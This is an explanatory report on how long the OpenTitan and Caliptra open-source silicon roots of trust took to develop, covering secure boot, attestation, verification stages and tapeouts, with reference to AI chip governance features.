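# How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took to develop, and what reusing them could save for AI chip governance features

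## What a silicon root of trust does and how a chip reaches production

A silicon root of trust is the hardware and first firmware that a computer trusts without checking, and on which its other security checks depend. It prevents the machine from starting with unauthorized firmware, and it lets the machine prove its identity and what firmware it runs to a remote party. Manufacturers have mostly kept their designs secret, but OpenTitan, which dates from 2019, and Caliptra, which dates from 2022, are open-source designs that other companies can inspect and reuse. They matter for AI chip governance because a chip that enforces or verifies a rule on its own use, such as a limit on where it may operate, first needs a trustworthy way to report its identity and firmware. How soon such features could exist depends partly on how long a root of trust takes to build and how much of that work a new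 chip could reuse from an earlier one.

### One boot, from power-on to attestation

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how a chip of this design starts up. At first, the hardware lets the processor run code only from the boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon at manufacture. The ROM mainly checks the next piece of firmware, ROM_EXT. It reads a header that names a public key and looks for that key among those the manufacturer wrote into one-time-programmable memory. It then computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input does, and checks the manufacturer's digital signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, the ROM makes ROM_EXT executable and jumps to it. Otherwise, the ROM tries a second stored copy, and if that fails too, the chip does not start. The hash can also include the chip's identity number, so a manufacturer can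 sign firmware only for particular chips.

ROM_EXT then repeats the procedure on the firmware of the chip's current owner, using the owner's keys. Engineers call this chain of signature checks secure boot. The chain starts with the ROM, which no earlier firmware verifies. A hardware circuit checks a hash of the ROM's contents at start-up, but an intact ROM can still contain a programming mistake. A company can update firmware after a chip ships, but not the ROM or the chip's circuits. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated bug-finding in root-of-trust code, points out that flaws in the boot ROM or in the RTL (register-transfer level, the source code that describes a chip's digital logic) persist in every deployed device.

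Secure boot by itself gives an outsider no evidence of which firmware ran. An old, faulty version has a valid signature just as the newest does, and either may run unless the chip also enforces a minimum version. Measured boot provides this evidence by having each stage hash the next one before running it and keep the result, called a measurement.

A bare list of measurements would still convince nobody, since malicious firmware could report false ones. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, deals with this by making the chip's keys depend on the measurements. The formula appears in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard:

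`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))`

UDS is the unique device secret, a random value that differs from chip to chip. FMC is the first measured code, the firmware that runs directly after DICE, and H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash that mixes the secret with the measurement so that nobody can recover the secret from the output. The firmware derives its keys from this output, which is called the compound device identifier, or CDI. The standard also permits a plain hash of the two values joined, `H(UDS || H(FMC))`, but notes that HMAC protects the secret better.

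Much of the security depends on the order of the steps. After a reset, DICE measures the firmware, computes the CDI, blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset, wipes any traces of the UDS from memory, and only then hands control and the CDI to the firmware. Suppose an attacker has replaced the genuine firmware F with an altered version F′. The chip now computes HMAC(UDS, H(F′)). Because H(F′) differs from H(F), the CDI differs, and so does every key derived from it. The attacker may well know H(F), since anyone with a copy of the genuine firmware can compute it, but computing the genuine CDI also requires the UDS, which the chip locked before the altered firmware started running.

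A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI. This is useful if a bug has leaked the old value, because a thief can then impersonate the device only until the patch is installed. However, stored data would become unreadable if its encryption key changed at every update. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* therefore specifies two parallel chains of keys. The attestation chain depends on the exact measurements, while the sealing chain, which protects stored data, depends on a tag that stays the same across approved updates. OpenTitan also mixes the chip's life-cycle state and debug mode into the first key, so that a chip with debugging enabled cannot produce the keys of a locked one.

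Real designs repeat the derivation at each stage. In the Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra's code, the first firmware stage combines its own CDI with a hash of the next stage to produce that stage's CDI, and signs a certificate for the resulting key. The certificate at the top of the chain is one that the manufacturer signed for the individual chip. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of its measurements, and a remote verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with those of firmware it accepts. A successful check establishes which firmware the chip booted, but not whether that firmware has bugs.

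### Discrete chips and integrated blocks

A discrete root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board, and an integrated one is a block inside a larger chip. OpenTitan comes in both forms. Earl Grey is a complete chip, and Darjeeling is a subsystem for a larger system-on-chip (SoC), according to *OpenTitan*, the project page of lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the design. Caliptra exists only as a small block, about a quarter of a square millimeter in a modern manufacturing process.

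Discrete chips and integrated blocks have different weak points. CHIPS Alliance argues that a physical attacker of reasonable skill can bypass a discrete chip's checks by placing a device on the wires between the chip and the memory that holds the firmware. Reaching the inside of an SoC is much harder, but an integrated block depends on its host for much of what it reports. In Caliptra's simpler mode, the host's own ROM fetches the host firmware, measures it and stores the measurement in Caliptra. Caliptra's ROM has room for eight of these measurements before Caliptra's own firmware starts, and a host that needs more must disable attestation until the next cold reset. A mistake by the integrator, the company that places the block in its chip, can therefore compromise attestation even if the block has no fault.

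The distinction matters even more for the schedule. A discrete root of trust needs its own tapeout (sending the finished physical layout to the factory), samples and tests. Its developers have to allow time for all of these, but they don't have to wait for anyone else's processor. The developers of an integrated block finish when they release the source code. The block isn't made in silicon until a host chip containing it goes to the factory, and that date may well depend on the host's processors and memory interfaces. If the block is late for the host's design freeze, the integrator has to delay the host or leave the block for the next generation. Because development ends at different points for the two forms, a comparison of Earl Grey's development time with Caliptra's is fair only if both are measured to the same milestone.

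### The stages and the evidence that ends them

OpenTitan publishes the criteria its blocks must meet to move from one stage to the next. It describes the stages as similar to typical chip-design stages but less rigid, so they are a reasonable guide to the early part of any such project.

Specification comes first. An author writes up the proposed block, the community comments, and a technical committee votes. An approved specification ends the stage.

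Engineers then write the RTL, which OpenTitan grades from D0 to D3. A block reaches D1 once its registers are defined and it passes a basic smoke test. At D2 it has every feature in the specification, and at D2S it also has every planned countermeasure against attack. It reaches D3 once engineers have fixed all known bugs and cleared the warnings from automatic code checkers, including warnings about signals that pass between parts of the chip running on different clocks.

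Design verification, the testing of the RTL by simulation and proof before manufacture, runs alongside and has its own grades. V1 means a test environment works and a test plan exists, V2 means engineers have carried out the plan, and V3 means they have met the remaining coverage targets. Coverage is the share of the code, and of the situations listed in advance, that the tests have exercised. It reveals what hasn't been tested but doesn't prove that the tested parts are correct. The stage ends with a sign-off review, in which the committee or its nominees recheck the specification, the code, the test plan and every waiver. OpenTitan's scale stops there, though its developers have written that they might later add a "Silicon Proven" stage. A signed-off block is therefore pre-validated only in the weaker sense that it has been verified in simulation, and it has not necessarily been tested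 in a manufactured chip.

RTL freeze is the point after which the logic changes only to fix serious faults. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) describes it as a judgment that the digital design is complete and good enough that a tapeout is expected to succeed. Google supported this judgment with coverage above 90% for the individual blocks and the whole chip, and with more than 40,000 tests run every night. lowRISC's release notes for an engineering-sample candidate suggest that a team can freeze a design with known shortcomings. Coverage was about 82% for the debug module and 76% for the USB block, which passed only 49% of its tests. The developers granted waivers for both blocks, with mitigation plans, accepted several known faults that software would have to work around, and left out one requested feature for lack of time.

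After the freeze, engineers turn the RTL into logic gates, arrange the gates and wires into a physical layout, and check that the layout meets its timing requirements and the factory's rules. This stage ends with tapeout. The factory then makes a small batch of engineering samples, which are early chips for testing rather than volume sale. Their arrival in the laboratory is the next milestone that outsiders might see announced.

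Silicon testing looks for faults that earlier tests could not reproduce. Before manufacture, developers often run a design on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic, but an FPGA does not behave exactly like the final chip. In its notes, lowRISC mentions stray data on one interface after deep sleep and attributes it to the FPGA waking too fast because it does not model power-up delays correctly. Errors that appear only in the real chip are more costly than those that appear only on the FPGA. The stage ends with test results and a decision to go into production, work around the faults in firmware, or make a respin, which is a further tapeout that corrects them.

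A second tapeout can add features as well as fix bugs. Between Earl Grey's tapeout for engineering samples and its tapeout for production, its developers added hash modes, reduced the chip's area and replaced the random-number circuits that some of its countermeasures rely on. Such changes require part of the verification to be redone. Under OpenTitan's rules, a bug sends a signed-off block back to an earlier stage, and new features start a new version whose stages are reset. When the production chip's feature set was settled, blocks without major changes had reached at least design stage D2S and verification stage V2S, and the others had reached at least D2 and V1. Adding a governance feature to a signed-off block would also start a new version and reset its stages.

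Certification brings in outsiders, often while other work continues. Three schemes come up repeatedly:

- FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, under which an accredited laboratory tests a module and a government program validates the result.
- Common Criteria is an international standard under which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product against a written set of security requirements, to a stated depth.
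- OCP S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) is a program of the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-center hardware, in which approved reviewers audit a device's hardware and firmware and produce a short report that buyers can consult.

The first two end in a certificate for a particular product or module. A S.A.F.E. report provides less. NCC Group, a security consultancy, describes it only as an assurance that a review took place in a common, standardized way. lowRISC states that OpenTitan's design aims to meet FIPS and Common Criteria requirements, but a stated aim is weaker than either a certificate or a S.A.F.E. report. How far a certificate for a root of trust applies to its host chip is a separate question.

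Before a chip can attest to anything, the manufacturer must give it an identity. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two ways to do this. The chip can generate its own secrets and export only a public key for the manufacturer to sign, or a secured appliance can generate the secrets faster and inject them into the chip. A signed certificate or an entry in a trusted registry for each chip shows that this step is complete. Even with a sound chip design, a careless factory can make this step insecure. CHIPS Alliance warns that with Caliptra 1.0 alone, an attacker between the chip and the signing equipment could submit their own certificate request, and the manufacturer would then certify an impostor.

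Volume shipment is the last stage and the easiest to confirm, because the chip appears in products. OpenTitan reached this stage in March 2026, in Chromebooks.

### What "open source" covers

For both designs, the open part includes the RTL, the firmware, the tests and the documentation. Google counted about 1.5 million lines of code in OpenTitan's repository at the freeze, roughly a third of them hardware description. Anyone can simulate the design or load it onto an FPGA. Some of the verification evidence, namely the waiver documents for Earl Grey's weaker blocks and several review checklists, went only to project partners.

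Nobody can manufacture a chip from the open part alone. lowRISC lists the missing pieces as analog circuits, memories and power components from the factory, and vendor-specific software, and says they are typically closed. The factory's process descriptions, which engineers need to produce a layout, are usually confidential, as is the layout. CHIPS Alliance places factory components, analog circuits, physical countermeasures, certification and testing after manufacture outside Caliptra's scope.

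These parts are central to security. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* places the clocks, voltage regulators, random number source and physical tamper sensors in the analog part of the design. The interface to these circuits is public, but a company that moves the design to another factory has to obtain or design suitable versions of them, produce a new layout and test the result in silicon. CHIPS Alliance intends integrators to use Caliptra's code unmodified, so most of their own work is on these parts and the connections to the host chip.

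## OpenTitan's first chip, Earl Grey, from announcement to Chromebooks

Google had used roots of trust for a decade before it announced OpenTitan. Its first devices with off-the-shelf root-of-trust chips date from 2009, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The vendors gave little or no access to the chips' source code, so Google couldn't fully check what the chips guaranteed. Parts of the right size, function and cost were also getting harder to find. By 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own design, and it named the resulting proprietary chip Titan. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, the earliest Titan designs date from 2014, and later generations drew on experience with manufacturing and deployment.

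Google says OpenTitan "started from scratch" in 2018, though Nuvoton, the Taiwanese company that now makes Earl Grey, described the project's approach as based on what Google had learned from designing Titan. A team without that experience might well have taken longer.

Google and lowRISC announced OpenTitan on 5 November 2019. The other founding partners were Nuvoton, the Swiss university ETH Zurich, the security company G+D Mobile Security and the storage manufacturer Western Digital. The repository already contained 2,500 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 16 hardware blocks, so measuring the schedule from the announcement is convenient but leaves out earlier work. OpenTitan's published history gives only the year 2018 for the start, so the private phase lasted between 10 and 22 months.

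### The intervals

The dates below are those on which Google or lowRISC announced each milestone. The months are rounded, and the days are exact.

| From | To | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 5 November 2019 | RTL freeze, 15 June 2023 | 43 months (1,318 days) | Design and verification |
| RTL freeze, 15 June 2023 | Validated samples, 13 February 2024 | 8 months (243 days) | Layout, manufacture and testing of engineering samples |
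| Validated samples, 13 February 2024 | Start of production fabrication, 6 February 2025 | 12 months (359 days) | Revised design and second tapeout |
| Start of production fabrication, 6 February 2025 | Shipment in Chromebooks, 4 March 2026 | 13 months (391 days) | Volume production, firmware and product integration |
| **Announcement** | **Shipment** | **76 months (2,311 days)** | |

The four intervals add up to 76 months, or about six years and four months. Counting from 2018 instead gives 86 to 98 months. About 33 of the 76 months came after the RTL freeze, when the digital logic of the first version was complete.

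An announcement can come after the event, and this matters most for February 2025. When Google announced that month that production fabrication had started, it already had finished production chips available for laboratory testing. The factory must have started making them earlier, so the third interval was somewhat shorter than the table suggests, and the fourth somewhat longer.

### When Earl Grey taped out, and how many times

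OpenTitan's history page lists "Earl Grey tapeout" under November 2023. However, the text below that heading describes an early release of a secure execution environment for an SoC, whereas Earl Grey is a separate chip. An OpenTitan page with an older version of the history has the same mismatch.

lowRISC's press release *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) dates the first discrete tapeout to June 2023. It then describes a November 2023 announcement in almost the same words as the history page, and says that this release allowed partners to embed OpenTitan in their own SoCs, which fits Darjeeling, the integrated design. The heading on the history page is therefore probably a mistake, and June 2023 is the better date for Earl Grey.

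June is still only an approximate date for the tapeout, because engineers have to complete the physical layout after the RTL freeze. On 15 June, Google announced that the project had released the design for synthesis (the conversion of RTL into logic gates), layout and fabrication. lowRISC's announcement treated the freeze and the tapeout as practically the same event. lowRISC then published another release candidate for the engineering samples on 29 June.

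Two explanations could reconcile these dates. Layout engineers may have been working on earlier versions for weeks, so that they could send the files to the factory almost as soon as the logic was final. Notes from 1 June support this. They mention timing constraints for synthesis and an engineering change order, which usually means a late correction to a design that is already in layout. Alternatively, lowRISC may have used "tapeout" for the handover to the layout team, in which case the factory received the files later in 2023. The intervals in the table are the same under either explanation.

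Earl Grey had two documented tapeouts, one for engineering samples and one for the production chip. OpenTitan's *Earlgrey PROD M2* release notes, dated 8 April, list changes made after the first tapeout in preparation for the second. The notes give no year, but April 2024 was the only April between the first tapeout and the start of production. Neither Google nor lowRISC mentions a third tapeout, though a manufacturer could make a small correction to a layout without announcing it.

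The second tapeout also seems to have been planned. lowRISC announced in the same press release that the first chips worked and that an updated Earl Grey was on its way. It reported no fault that made the samples unusable. The production tapeout date isn't public, but the laboratory chips of February 2025 imply that it took place well before then, probably in the second half of 2024.

### Forty-three months of design and verification

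In December 2020, Google reported that OpenTitan had grown in its first year from 16 hardware blocks to 29, and from about 30,000 lines of verification code to 66,000. The project had also set up a technical committee, which approved nine design proposals, and published a security model covering secure boot, device identity, attestation and the transfer of a chip to a new owner. Google and Nuvoton announced that they were working together on the first discrete chip, and Google said it looked forward to sharing more about the chip's tapeout "in the coming months".

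The RTL freeze came 30 months later. This suggests that the developers expected to finish much earlier than they did, but it doesn't prove a 30-month delay, because Google had promised news rather than a tapeout date.

Over these 30 months, the number of blocks rose only from 29 to 34 by lowRISC's count, while the number of commits more than tripled, from 6,100 to over 20,000. Commits are a crude measure because one may fix a typo and another may add a whole feature. Still, most of the work probably went into completing, hardening and testing blocks that already existed in some form by the end of 2020.

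The developers also added two stages, D2S and V2S, to their documentation around late 2021, two years after the announcement, according to a copy of the commit log hosted by Open Se Cura, another open-source project. These stages cover countermeasures against attack. Adding them probably meant more work on blocks that had seemed nearly complete, although neither lowRISC nor Google has given this as a reason for the schedule.

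Several organizations joined OpenTitan during this period, and there is no record of a founding partner leaving. Seagate, a storage manufacturer, and G+D, a founding partner, joined the steering committee in 2020. Winbond (a memory manufacturer affiliated with Nuvoton), Rivos (a processor company) and zeroRISC (a security start-up) had joined the project by the RTL freeze. By February 2024 lowRISC listed nine other coalition members, and all nine were still on Google's list a year later.

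Some people changed roles during the project. Dominic Rizzo, who founded OpenTitan, was still its project director at the RTL freeze in June 2023, but by then he was also running zeroRISC. eeNews Europe's *zeroRISC, Nuvoton, Winbond produce OpenTitan secure silicon* names him as its founder and chief executive and dates the company to April 2023. Google counts the ability to keep expertise "regardless of employer" among the benefits of open development, and Rizzo seems to be an example. Nothing suggests that changes in membership delayed the chip.

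#### How complete the blocks were at the freeze

The best evidence on the last weeks before the first tapeout comes from lowRISC's notes for its release candidates, dated 13 May, 1 June and 29 June. The notes also omit the year, but they describe candidates for the engineering samples, so they date from 2023. For this release only, the developers defined two temporary grades, D2.5 and V2.5. A block at V2.5 has met the V2 or V2S criteria and some of the V3 criteria, but its coverage only has to reach the V2S level.

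| Verification grade | Blocks on 13 May | Blocks on 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| V2.5 | 13 | 31 |
| V2S | 19 | 2 |
| V1 | 2 | 1 |
| V0 (not yet at V1) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **35** | **35** |

Eighteen blocks therefore advanced to V2.5 in less than seven weeks. The RTL freeze fell in the middle of this period, so a good deal of testing was still under way at the freeze. The samples didn't need the two blocks that remained at V2S, a pattern generator and a pulse-width modulator. The design grades didn't change in these weeks, with 14 blocks at D3 and the other 21 at D2.5.

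The results of one check got worse just before the May release. A signal that passes between parts of the chip on different clocks can arrive at the wrong moment and be misread. Automatic analysis of these crossings had found no errors a few days before the release, but last-minute changes to one block then produced 67. The developers described them as mostly a matter of updating waivers and promised to deal with them in the next release. In their notes of 29 June, they said they had not done so "due to resourcing and tooling constraints". They had extended another method, which randomizes the timing of such signals in simulation, from 24 to 39 of the 43 test environments.

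This is one of the few places where the developers say that a shortage of people or tools constrained them. It shows that the team was under pressure near the end, but it can't explain the years of development before that.

#### What the test figures mean

Google's figure of more than 40,000 tests a night counts test runs rather than distinct tests. The developers run the same test many times, typically with different random inputs. In a May 2024 report on OpenTitan's public test dashboard, one test of the whole chip had 20 runs and several others had three or five.

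Simulating a whole chip is also slow. One test in that report took up to 2.7 hours of computing time to simulate about 56 milliseconds of the chip's operation. Developers can run thousands of such jobs in parallel overnight, but an engineer may have to wait hours to learn whether a correction worked. Any chip this complex would have the same problem, whether or not its code were public.

Claims about test coverage also need caution. lowRISC wrote only that coverage was "typically" above 90%, a more careful claim than Google's. The I2C block, which connects the chip to slow peripherals, was a weak spot on 13 May, as were the debug module and the USB block. More than 90% of the I2C block's test runs passed, but the tests had exercised only about half of the states and transitions in its control logic. The block had reached V2.5 by the end of June.

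In 2023 Google described coverage above 90% as at or above the level of typical closed-source designs. In *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), it used the stronger phrase "the highest industry standards". An anonymous Hacker News commenter disputed the later wording, claiming to have worked on projects that reached 100% coverage for most of the design, but considered OpenTitan's level decent by commercial standards and far above most open-source hardware. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Google's earlier wording does seem safer.

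### Eight months from the freeze to working samples

This interval ran from the end of layout to the first laboratory tests. In June 2023, Google and lowRISC expected engineering samples by the end of the year. lowRISC announced "validated chips in hand" on 13 February 2024. The developers needed some time to test the chips after receiving them, so the samples probably arrived on schedule or only slightly late.

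In 2020, the developers predicted quite well how long it would take to turn a finished design into a chip, but they seem to have been far too optimistic about when the design would be finished. This is only one project, but the difference fits the nature of the work, since layout and manufacture follow a known sequence while verification keeps turning up unpredictable bugs.

lowRISC called this milestone "commercial availability", which could give the impression that customers could buy the chip in quantity. In fact, zeroRISC and Nuvoton offered it through an early access program, and Google later described the 2024 chips as engineering samples. Anyone measuring the time to a usable product should take the 2026 date.

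### The revised design and post-quantum boot

Eight weeks after announcing the working samples, the developers settled the features of the production version. The release notes of 8 April 2024 list changes to 25 hardware blocks, the ROM, and the chip's connections. Much of this work must have started before the samples came back from the factory, because eight weeks is very little time for so many changes.

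Some of the changes fixed faults that the developers had knowingly left in the samples. For example, the block that measures analog voltages could get stuck in a mode that used too much power while the rest of the chip was asleep. In June 2023 the developers planned only to reduce the problem in software, but they corrected the circuit in the production version. They also fixed a timing error in the I2C block, which had counted part of each clock pulse twice. This may explain the inaccurate I2C frequencies they had reported the year before. In the life-cycle controller, which determines whether a chip is in testing, development or production, they fixed a bug in a signal that passed between parts of the chip running on different clocks. It isn't clear whether the automatic analysis they had left unfinished would have found it.

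Other changes made attacks harder. Earl Grey runs two copies of its processor in lockstep. Both execute the same instructions, and the chip raises an alarm if their results differ. In the samples, a single bit turned this comparison on, so an attacker who flipped it, perhaps with a voltage pulse or a laser, could in principle have turned the protection off. The production version uses a four-bit signal, so flipping one bit is no longer enough. The developers also changed how the processor encodes register addresses, again to resist deliberately induced faults.

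Other changes reduced cost. For instance, the USB block now uses a memory with one port, which takes less area than the earlier memory with two.

About ten months passed between these notes and the announcement of production. In that time the developers had to finish security hardening and verification, produce a new layout, send it to the factory and get chips back. They also worked on software. Code changes from autumn 2024 listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, include work on the firmware that gives each chip its identity at the factory, the rules for changing a chip's owner, and boot firmware.

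A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most secure-boot systems use, which would let an attacker sign malicious firmware as if they were the manufacturer. Earl Grey therefore also supports SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+), a signature scheme whose security depends only on hash functions. The boot ROM checks the signature, so this feature had to be in the design before tapeout.

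This feature seems not to have delayed the chip by much. The notes of April 2024 describe moving the SPHINCS+ keys from the ROM into one-time-programmable memory, so the ROM must already have had some support for the scheme by then. The move lets a manufacturer choose the keys when it programs a chip, without a new tapeout. NIST, the US standards agency, standardized the scheme in 2024 (heise online, *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks*, 2025).

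The developers did not delay Earl Grey to add hardware designed for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, two post-quantum algorithms. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) explains that some post-quantum algorithms became standards only in August 2024, and that it made sense to let the standards settle before a major hardware upgrade. Waiting would have meant changing the cryptographic hardware and enlarging the memories after the production design had been settled. Earl Grey 2 will include hardware for both algorithms, and lowRISC expects design work on it to continue through the first half of 2027.

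### Thirteen months from production to Chromebooks

Nuvoton had supplied controllers for Chromebooks and Google servers for about a decade when it began producing Earl Grey, according to lowRISC's *Nuvoton Develops OpenTitan based Security Chip as Next Gen Security Solution*. By June 2024, Nuvoton (2024) had announced that ChromeOS planned to use the chip, so Google had chosen the first product well before production began. The search for a customer therefore did not cause the delay after February 2025.

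In February 2025 Google expected Nuvoton to supply larger volumes that spring and Chromebooks with the chip to follow later in the year. The reference firmware for provisioning and for applications was still "coming soon". Google announced the first shipments on 4 March 2026, just over two months after the end of 2025. Some devices may have gone on sale slightly before the announcement, but the chip seems to have missed its target.

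Google hasn't explained why. The firmware is one possible cause, since a Chromebook manufacturer can't finish testing a machine until the software on its security chip is stable. Another is the timing of new models. Manufacturers normally introduce a new security chip with a new model, so if the chip or its firmware is a few weeks late, the chip may have to wait for the next model. Both explanations are inferences, and the cause could also have been a problem with production volumes or the laptops themselves.

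Google's data centers are getting the chip later than Chromebooks, although the 2019 announcement listed data-center servers first among the intended uses. In February 2025 Google expected to integrate the chip into its data centers shortly after the Chromebooks. In March 2026 it wrote that this work was under way and should be complete later that year.

There is no public sign yet that Google has deployed Earl Grey in its data centers. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute testing the chip's resistance to physical attack, describes it as deployed in Chromebooks and "soon" in Google data centers. lowRISC's July 2026 announcement of Earl Grey 2 and its *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (25 August 2026) mention only Chromebooks as a product containing the original chip. Google doesn't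 always announce what it installs in its own servers, so the deployment may have begun quietly, and it could still begin before the end of the year. Still, lowRISC would have had good reason to mention such a prominent customer.

The data center deployment is more relevant to AI chip governance than the laptop one, since most large AI systems run in data centers. Earl Grey took 76 months to reach a laptop. Its path to a server has already taken longer, though nobody outside Google can yet say by how much.

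### What another security chip would have to repeat

Earl Grey took longer partly because it was the first chip of its kind. Google acknowledges that being first brings challenges but doesn't list them. The University of Cambridge, where lowRISC began, says that applying open-source methods to hardware required a new way for organizations to work together, which lowRISC calls the Silicon Commons. The developers also had to write the sign-off stages, the security model and much of the test infrastructure. They did nearly all of this work in the first 43 months, and a later project can reuse the results.

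lowRISC's current plans indicate how large the difference could be. It intends to design Peppermint, a small OpenTitan root of trust for wearables and microcontrollers, in the second half of 2026, and to complete its software and verification in the first half of 2027. That would take about a year, compared with 43 months for the public part of Earl Grey's design phase alone. But Peppermint is a smaller design, the estimate doesn't include manufacture, and the project's 2020 expectations for Earl Grey are a reason to treat its forecasts with some caution.

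The effect of openness is harder to judge. It created work that a single company could have skipped or done less thoroughly. By the end of 2020 the project had 35,000 lines of documentation, and design changes that needed a formal proposal had to go through a committee with members from several organizations. Google argues that openness also saved effort, because partners shared the maintenance and could collaborate efficiently. In the Hacker News discussion, someone who worked on OpenTitan recalls that academic findings could improve the first generation of silicon, whereas researchers usually see a security chip only after it is on sale. Finding a weakness before tapeout could avoid the need for a later revision.

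These accounts come mostly from people with a stake in the project, and there is no closed version of Earl Grey to compare it with. Makers of proprietary security chips seldom publish when they started a design, what they left unfinished at the design freeze or how many tapeouts they needed. OpenTitan may look slow partly because its delays are public. Openness may well have added time to the design phase through coordination and saved time through shared labor, but nobody can measure the net effect from the published record.

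The rest of the schedule would apply to almost any discrete security chip, since its developers would also have to produce a layout, wait for the factory to make the chip, test samples, write provisioning firmware and fit the chip into a product. These steps took about 33 months for Earl Grey, including the second version. A team that used its first silicon in production could save several of those months, but the chip would have known faults and weaker protection against physical attack. In Earl Grey's first version, for example, one bit controlled the comparison between the chip's two processors.

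## Darjeeling, the OpenTitan design for use inside larger chips

OpenTitan's second design, Darjeeling, is a test of how much work reuse can save under favorable conditions, because its developers derived it from Earl Grey within the same project and with help from several of the same partners. Like Caliptra, Darjeeling is an integrated root of trust, so it has no tapeout of its own. It reached silicon when Rivos, a start-up developing server chips for AI, built it into an SoC.

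### Turning a chip into a block

According to its datasheet, Darjeeling has much the same main processing and cryptographic parts as Earl Grey. The developers kept the processor and its lockstep copy, the accelerators for encryption, hashing and public-key signatures, the random number generator, the life-cycle controller, and the alert handler, which responds to signs of an attack. They removed connections that a block inside an SoC doesn't need. Earl Grey has four serial ports, three I2C blocks and a USB port, whereas Darjeeling has one serial port, one I2C block and no USB. The USB block had tested poorly in Earl Grey, so leaving it out probably saved some verification work.

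The memories changed more.

| Memory | Earl Grey | Darjeeling |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded flash | 1,024 KiB | None listed |
| Main working memory (SRAM) | 128 KiB | 64 KiB |
| SRAM shared with the host chip | None | 1,024 KiB |
| Boot ROM | 32 KiB | 96 KiB, in two partitions |
| One-time-programmable memory | 2 KiB | 16 KiB |

Earl Grey can store its firmware internally because its flash retains data without power. Darjeeling uses SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so it has to load its firmware from outside and check it each time the power comes on. OpenTitan still lists a flash controller among Darjeeling's blocks, probably as a remnant of Earl Grey, since the datasheet mentions several other remnants.

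The developers also wrote new blocks for communicating with the host. A direct memory access (DMA) controller copies data between Darjeeling and the rest of the SoC and can hash it on the way, so Darjeeling can measure firmware while loading it. Ten mailboxes carry messages, including one for debugging tools. The SoC proxy receives the host's interrupts, alerts, and requests to reset or wake up.

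These connections create risks that a separate chip doesn't have. For example, Darjeeling's processor can run code from the shared SRAM. If an attacker controlled another part of the host and could write to that memory after the signature check, they could replace the approved firmware with their own. Darjeeling's design therefore includes logic that filters and translates the addresses its processor uses outside the block, but the integrator also has to restrict what the rest of the host can reach.

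Darjeeling also differs from Earl Grey in power and timing. It is meant to stay on all the time and supports only light sleep, while Earl Grey can enter deep sleep. OpenTitan gives example clock speeds of 1 GHz for the core and 250 MHz for the peripherals in a recent manufacturing process. Engineers have to show that the circuits meet those speeds in the host chip's process, so they can't reuse Earl Grey's layout and timing results.

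Darjeeling changed the handling of secrets in two ways. First, its key manager supports the DICE Protection Environment, a Trusted Computing Group interface that lets other components use DICE keys without holding the underlying secrets. Second, in code changes public by December 2025, the contributor Samuel Ortiz reserved parts of the one-time-programmable memory for values that belong to the host and not to the root of trust. The memory must also hold at least two keys, one for transferring the chip to a new owner and one for checking a signed list of further keys. The list can be in external flash, because an attacker who altered it there couldn't produce a valid signature.

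A separate team, Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024), made many of the same changes. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* describes how they adapted Earl Grey for use inside an SoC because Darjeeling wasn't finished. They added a mailbox, a DMA engine, and ways to boot without embedded flash, which may not be available in the host's manufacturing process. In their 22-nanometer implementation, the security block took up 1.7 of the SoC's 7.28 square millimeters. The team knew of Darjeeling's published design, so the two efforts weren't fully independent. Still, the similarity suggests that moving a discrete root of trust into a larger chip requires most of these changes, and that another integrator starting from Earl Grey would have to make them too.

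### What the developers had to verify again

A block that the developers didn't change can keep its tests and much of its verification record. From February 2024, Earl Grey's working samples also showed that the shared blocks functioned in silicon. In lowRISC's announcement of the samples, Rivos co-founder Mark Hayter referred to "silicon-proven IP". This was pre-validation in the stronger sense, but only for the shared blocks. It didn't cover the DMA controller, the mailboxes, the SoC proxy or the extended key manager, because Earl Grey contains none of them.

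Darjeeling could not inherit a grade for the whole design either. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* requires every block, and separately the complete design, to reach D3 and at least V2 for RTL freeze. Engineers must also have checked the signals that cross between different clocks or resets, and settled the floorplan, the rough arrangement of blocks on the chip. Darjeeling's connections were new, so its developers needed new tests of how the blocks work together. The floorplan depends partly on the host chip, so the developers may not have been able to settle it without an integrator.

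OpenTitan doesn't seem to have published the dates when Darjeeling met these milestones. In a copy of the datasheet from 17 November 2025, OpenTitan still described parts of the design as under active development, on a side branch of the repository. The developers were still building the test infrastructure for the debug crossbar, through which debugging tools reach the life-cycle controller. The address translation logic and the module that controls the host's test and debug access were also unfinished. Some bus connections were missing because the tool that generates them wasn't mature.

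Reuse also left the developers with parts to remove. The design still had Earl Grey's pin-sharing circuits and its division into always-on and switchable power areas, although Darjeeling never switches any area off. Until the developers remove these parts, verification engineers have to test them or show that they are harmless.

### What happened in October 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By June 2023 | Architecture and specification work under way |
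| 13 November 2023 | Early release of the design |
| February 2024 | Full production release still to come |
| April 2024 | Rivos raises money to tape out its first chips |
| October 2025 | Rivos reports secure provisioning |
| January 2026 | lowRISC describes Darjeeling as in production at Rivos |

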